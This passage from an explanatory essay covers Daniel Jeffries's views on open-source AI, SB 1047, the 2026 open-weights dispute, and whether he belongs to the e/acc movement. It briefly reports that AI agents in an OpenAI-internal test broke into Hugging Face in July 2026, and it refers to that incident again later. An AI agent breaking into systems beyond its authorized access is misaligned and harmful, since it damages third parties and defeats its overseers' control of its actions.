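Ng's rule works well for hospitals, carmakers and banks, which a regulator can inspect. It works less well for somebody who downloads a model to attack computers, because he is already willing to break the law against hacking. A motor also supplies only a small part of what makes a bomb dangerous, whereas a capable model can supply most of the skill an attacker lacks. Governments already control explosives and dangerous germs at the source for this reason. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test inside OpenAI, so a law that covered only finished applications might not have applied to them.

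On 26 May 2024 Jeffries attacked SB 1047 on X by accusing Dan Hendrycks of deliberately deceiving people about it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Jeffries had listened to him for several hours and found him "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous". In his published talking points, Hendrycks said the bill protected open-source AI and the fine-tuning of models (further training to adapt them). Jeffries alleged that Hendrycks knew this was false.

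As evidence, Jeffries offered the text of the bill and Hendrycks's p(doom), which he put at 80 per cent. Neither shows that Hendrycks was lying. Someone who fears extinction can honestly believe that a bill leaves most open-source developers alone, and the $100 million threshold gave Hendrycks some reason to believe it. Jeffries had written in his essay that most of his opponents "are not bad people". Andreessen also accepts that many of the people he calls Baptists are sincere.

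Jeffries read the bill more carefully than he read Hendrycks. The version he quoted required a developer to be able to shut down "all copies and derivative models" on computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying that the person was the developer. No developer could do that once strangers had downloaded a model. He also objected to a clause that counted a dangerous ability against a model even if the ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Ng's complaint about liability was much the same.

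By August the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control. Bengio (2024) wrote in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to place, that legislators had made this exception so that open-source developers could comply. He called the bill a bare minimum, because companies would assess their own risks and the largest had already promised to do similar things voluntarily. But he wrote that complying would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of the day. So the bill could well have discouraged companies from releasing the most powerful open models, though it did not ban such releases.

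That mattered to small companies too, although the threshold exempted them. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, explained why in a message attached to a September 2024 *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. He wrote that the open-source community relies on models that large organisations train and give away. If those organisations stopped, a start-up would lose its supply despite breaking no rule.

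Jeffries signed the letter as president of Kentauros AI. LeCun and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, also signed. So did three people from Andreessen's firm, but neither Andreessen nor Ng appears among the 228 entries. Jeffries told the governor that the "innovation crushing bill" would make California more like Europe, where he said regulation was killing start-ups. Verdon wrote that unclear rules would paralyse small companies, and did not use e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics. The first three signatories are Berkeley professors, and the signatories said they were "all for thoughtful regulation" based on evidence. Jeffries and Verdon wanted the same outcome for similar reasons, but so did many people with no connection to e/acc.

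Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng wrote "We won!", thanked LeCun for his advocacy and Andreessen for his influence, and quoted Newsom's complaint that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Another of Newsom's reasons supports Ng's case less well. Newsom worried that a law limited to the most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

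A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In May 2026 Jeffries warned on X that the big AI laboratories might become modern versions of the East India companies and get open models banned on "moronic national security grounds". He wanted an American company to lead in open models soon. LeCun (2026) quoted the post and replied that the "salvation" was Project Tapestry, an open-source AI effort.

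The dispute grew in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports followed that US officials might stop American businesses from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Andreessen's firm signed, and so did Jeffries's former employer Red Hat, but Kentauros AI is not on the list.

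The signatories repeat much of Jeffries's 2023 case. They begin with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, say that transparency can be safer than obscurity, and warn against leaving a vital technology to a few providers. Unlike Jeffries in his essay, they admit that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. OpenAI and Google also signed, although critics suspect them, among other companies, of wanting to shut out open models.

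Supporting open weights is also different from wanting AI to develop as fast as possible. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes another letter from the same week, in which 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it a few days after the company's rivals and partners began to back open weights.

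Anthropic was the best-known company missing from the open-weights letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with weaker ones exempt. He also doubted that openness helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology. An attacker with a capable enough model might quickly make a virus that could start a pandemic, while a vaccination campaign takes years. Programmers can often repair software within days, so the history of Linux is little reassurance about biological risks.

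LeCun doesn't believe him. Before the letter, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he had said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He compared them to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which he said had resisted the printing press. In November he wrote that Amodei had always exaggerated the dangers to "stay in control", as Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. Anthropic does sell closed models and would gain if open ones disappeared. But LeCun's November post was a reply to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or take back released weights, and the companies behind the July letter accept that point too.

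LeCun would have a stronger case if he argued from how the tests would work. If anyone will be able to remove a model's safeguards, testers should measure what it can do without them. An open model could then fail while an equally capable closed model passed, because the closed model's owner can monitor how people use it. Alexander writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, a strict test could soon keep the best of them off the market, even if no law mentions open weights. Whether that would be a disguised ban or a sensible precaution depends on how much harm the models would do.

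Alexander is neutral, and says that most AI safety organisations have been too, which doesn't fit Jeffries's picture of activists determined to crush open source. Alexander expects criminals to misuse open models, and governments to react after the first serious damage but well before a collapse. He thinks the chance for people to own their AI, without depending on a company's permission, is worth that risk. His plan relies on an early attack that is bad enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from, and he admits that bioterrorism might come without such a warning.

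The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the Hugging Face break-in involved no open weights, and treats the incident as evidence against keeping AI models closed. But the break-in doesn't show that an open model would have been safer, because a company can at least stop agents that run on its own computers.

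## Whether Jeffries accepted the accelerationist label, and who gave it to him

Jeffries and the founder of e/acc both asked Governor Newsom to veto the same bill, but it is unclear whether Jeffries considers himself an accelerationist. In his known statements, he neither accepts nor rejects the names "e/acc", "accelerationist" or "techno-optimist", and he doesn't comment on Andreessen's manifesto. He has written well over a hundred newsletters and also posts on X, so he may have mentioned them somewhere, and the lack of a known statement isn't evidence either way.

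### What he has said about speed

Jeffries has probably come closest to an accelerationist slogan in the title of an essay, "Let's Speed Up AI". On 8 February 2023 the technology blogger Stephen Arnold (2023), in *An Interesting View of AI Deployment*, summed up its 5,000 words as "Go faster". Arnold didn't name the author, but it was almost certainly Jeffries. Arnold quoted a sentence about the idea that "we can imagine every problem before it happens", and Jeffries used the identical sentence in his open-source essay later that year. Arnold's post appeared about nine months after e/acc began and six weeks before the open letter asking for a pause.

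The essay was a reply to an article in favour of slowing AI down. Arnold compared the essay's advice to firing a jet pack on a skier already going downhill, but also reported its argument that rapid, widespread use would lead people to the right applications and controls. E/accs give much the same reason for speed. According to The New Atlantis, they argue that "we will only learn by doing".

Jeffries mentions neither e/acc nor Andreessen in the open-source essay. He may have finished it before Andreessen's manifesto came out on 16 October 2023, so his not mentioning Andreessen means especially little.

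His newsletter "American Decel", from 2024 or 2025, sounds more like the movement. It opens by complaining that "We were promised flying cars and moon colonies" but got "idiots dancing on TikTok". Andreessen also names deceleration as an enemy. But the investor Peter Thiel's firm complained about the lack of flying cars more than ten years earlier, and "decel" has spread well beyond e/acc. The news site 404 Media applied it to Donald Trump in the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

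Jeffries describes himself by occupation. His newsletter profile on Reletter reads "author, futurist, systems architect, and thinker", and his biography at TWIML AI is similar. Andreessen, by contrast, put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile.

### The future he hopes for

Jeffries wants "intelligence in abundance", and writes that more intelligence is better "nearly across the board". *A memo from the future*, his essay for Freethink, describes the result. It is set in 2069, when cheap energy, new kinds of computer, biotechnology and new materials have ended most scarcity. Robots improve through what he calls a flywheel, in which their work produces data that trains better robots, which then do more work. He advises people to bring together the computers and the capital, set the incentives, "and then get out of the way while the machine compounds".

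Jeffries and Andreessen share an argument about growth as well as a mood. Like Jeffries in that sentence, Andreessen describes growth that feeds on itself, which he calls the techno-capital machine, and he wants people to stop obstructing it.

At least in these essays, Jeffries doesn't share e/acc's physical explanation of growth. Jezos and bayeslord attribute growth to a tendency of matter to use up free energy, whereas Jeffries draws on history. He writes that Athens, Rome and Song China flourished while they were open to foreigners, trade and new ideas, and he calls for more visas and trade routes as well as more computers. People can choose to end that openness, as he says reactionaries did in China, so progress in his account depends on politics and could stop.

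He comes closer to e/acc when he writes about the human body. In his memo about 2069, many people have computers in their heads, parents have accepted gene editing, and living human neurons may run superintelligent systems. He writes that AI "moved inside and merged with us". But he begins the memo by congratulating his readers on still being alive, and he says that 2069 is "not a world without humans". The people in it fall ill, bring up children and queue for a Berlin nightclub, while the machines look after them. This is closer to Andreessen's promise that people will remain the masters of technology than to the e/acc founders' indifference about whether intelligence remains biological.

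Jeffries also expects intelligence to have limits. *No, AI won’t take all the jobs. Here’s why*, which Freethink published on 12 September 2025, says that "Intelligence does not scale to infinity" and that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S. Jeffries argues that companies will still need people to direct AI agents, correct them and check their work. As an example, he quotes a programmer whose AI wrote 99 per cent of a prototype but needed his help every 30 minutes. He adds that no machine will be able to "decide what matters".

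AI agents have become much more capable since then, so his forecast about jobs may prove wrong, but it is still good evidence of what he wants. He calls the fear that people will lose their place at the top of the food chain "a classic apocalypse tale" and replies that they will keep it. An e/acc who welcomed successors to humanity would have no reason to offer that reassurance.

Someone can also accept Jeffries's account of work without wanting AI to go faster. *AI Can Only Steal Your Job If You Tell It How* (2025), a blog post that lists his essay among its references, calls for public money for retraining and for the government to ensure that technology advances no faster than workers can retrain. An e/acc would regard the second proposal as deceleration.

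### The regulation he accepts

E/accs want AI to advance "with no guardrails or gatekeepers", according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*. Jeffries also strongly objects to gatekeepers, but he accepts some guardrails. In the open-source essay he asks for "sound, sane legislation that treads the middle way". He wants stricter risk assessment for self-driving cars, and he wants their makers to be better able to explain how the systems reach decisions. In the manifesto, by contrast, Andreessen lists risk management among the enemies.

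Jeffries wants legislators to judge each use of AI by the harm it could do. He complains that the European Union's AI Act put social media algorithms in the same "high risk" class as self-driving cars. The European Parliament's June 2023 draft did treat the recommendation systems of the largest social networks as high-risk, but legislators dropped this from the final law. He adds that nobody bans kitchen knives because of the occasional stabbing. The comparison suits image generators better than the most capable models, since one person with a knife can hurt only a few people.

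He went into more detail on a podcast about AI regulation. In *A Vision for a Balanced AI Future with Daniel Jeffries*, the host, Puri, lists autonomous weapons under "the need for regulation in areas exempted by governments". The EU's Act, for instance, does not apply to military systems. They also discussed liability for harm done by AI, how to prevent AI monopolies, and industry-specific rules. Puri describes Jeffries as advocating such rules and as sceptical that the world's governments will agree on common ones. Because this is Puri's summary, it is better evidence of Jeffries's concerns than of the laws he would support.

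In his essay on jobs, Jeffries treats regulation as an ordinary part of business. He expects companies to hire people to implement American and European AI standards, design safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and satisfy regulators. He also predicts that governments will tax AI agents if the agents displace many workers, though he doesn't welcome the tax.

These views put Jeffries closer to Ng, who would also regulate applications, than to the e/accs whom DT Next describes. He says what the maker of a self-driving car should have to do, but his "middle way" is vague about what developers should have to do before releasing the most powerful general models, which worry his opponents most. When California proposed requirements for such models in SB 1047, he attacked the whole bill and offered no weaker version he could support. An e/acc would have done the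 same, so his moderation makes a practical difference for cars and weapons but not, so far, for these models.

### Extremists, cults and enemies

Jeffries is milder than Andreessen about his opponents in some passages and much harsher in others. He grants that most opponents of open-source AI "are not bad people" but calls them "well intentioned extremists". He takes the phrase from a guide to stock characters in fiction, where it describes villains whose aims the heroes can respect but whose methods, "such as mass murder", they have to stop. His example is Thanos, the Marvel villain who kills half of all living things.

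Jeffries says some opponents hold opinions that belong with the manifesto of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. He later writes that people who believe in an AI apocalypse may not make rules for everyone else, "just as Ted Kaczynski doesn't get to shut down society". He is comparing beliefs and doesn't accuse anyone of planning violence. But the people he has in mind were asking elected governments to pass laws, as he was.

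He also mocks effective altruism as "Ineffective Altruism" and ties it to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who funded the movement and turned out to be a fraud. A donor's crimes don't bear on whether AI is dangerous. E/accs oppose effective altruism too, but plenty of people who have never heard of e/acc dislike effective altruists.

Andreessen aims his list of enemies at ideas, but one entry is the "ivory tower", whose credentialed experts he calls delusional and "disconnected from the real world" (quoted by Meyer in Fortune, 2023). In his memo, Jeffries also uses "disconnected from the real world", to describe "doomsayers" and "rabid anti-tech fanatics", but the phrase is too common to show that he borrowed it. Both men treat disagreement as a failure to see reality, which makes it easy for them to dismiss opponents without answering them.

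Andreessen condemns more ideas than Jeffries does, but Jeffries criticizes the people who hold them more personally. For example, he accused Hendrycks of knowingly lying about SB 1047, though he added that he would enjoy a meal and a glass of wine with him. Jeffries also contradicts himself: he describes most of the people spreading fear of AI as well-intentioned, but ends the open-source essay by calling that fear "just a con job, designed to fool you".

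Jeffries says that people who fear AI think like a cult, drawing on the linguist Amanda Montell's argument that cults hold people together with insider language. By that test, e/acc also looks like a cult, with terms such as "decels" and "doomers". Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe" in Andreessen's manifesto, and a sympathetic reader who shared the text on Andreessen's newsletter wondered whether this ideology, "along with e/acc and others", was turning into a religion. Jeffries also writes about "doomers" and tells his readers that "you are the revolution". But slang and slogans can't show that either side is wrong about AI.

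### How critics place him

No critic is known to have called Jeffries an e/acc. Those who name him were mostly responding to something he wrote. Alexander objected to the argument in the coffee thread, and grouped Jeffries with LeCun only because both men had used it. Malcolm replied to the open-source essay. Arnold came closest to the label when he wrote that "Let's Speed Up AI" would please "fans of the go-fast approach to technology", but he was describing the essay and didn't name its author.

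Other critics group better-known people with e/acc and don't mention Jeffries. 404 Media says Andreessen was stating a position that e/acc's posters and technology executives already held. That claim concerns his arguments, but there is also a good case that he is a member, because he took the name and honoured the founders as patron saints. Some effective altruists call LeCun an accelerationist only because e/accs argue much as he does. He has not taken the name. Jeffries has praised LeCun and agrees with much of what Andreessen says, but that is not enough to group him with e/acc.

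There is still a good case for grouping people by their arguments. E/acc has no membership list, and it spreads when people repeat its ideas. A legislator who hears that delay leads to deaths and that AI can be made safe only through use needs the same reply whether the speaker is Verdon or Jeffries. A person's arguments also help predict what they will do. Anyone who had read Jeffries in 2023 could have guessed which side he would take on SB 1047. Keeping AI open, the subject he cares about most, is also a cause of the movement. DT Next reports that e/acc held its coming-out party in 2023 under the name "Keep AI Open".

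But arguing for openness is not good evidence that someone belongs to the movement, because members don't do it much more often than other people. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, makes nearly the same case as Jeffries. It warns that rules made in the name of safety could concentrate power, and suggests that letting more people work on open models could make everyone safer, as it has in computer security. Yet it also supports regulating high-risk applications, as the EU proposed. Jeffries himself came to favor openness through Linux, more than twenty years before e/acc existed.

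Grouping people by argument also tends to attribute to them beliefs they never expressed. A reader who learns that Jeffries is an accelerationist may assume that he thinks the universe favours machines, or that he wouldn't mind if they replaced people. White supremacists who hope to bring on a race war also call themselves accelerationists. A critic can avoid these associations by saying that Jeffries and e/accs both expect AI to become safe through use, a claim readers can check.
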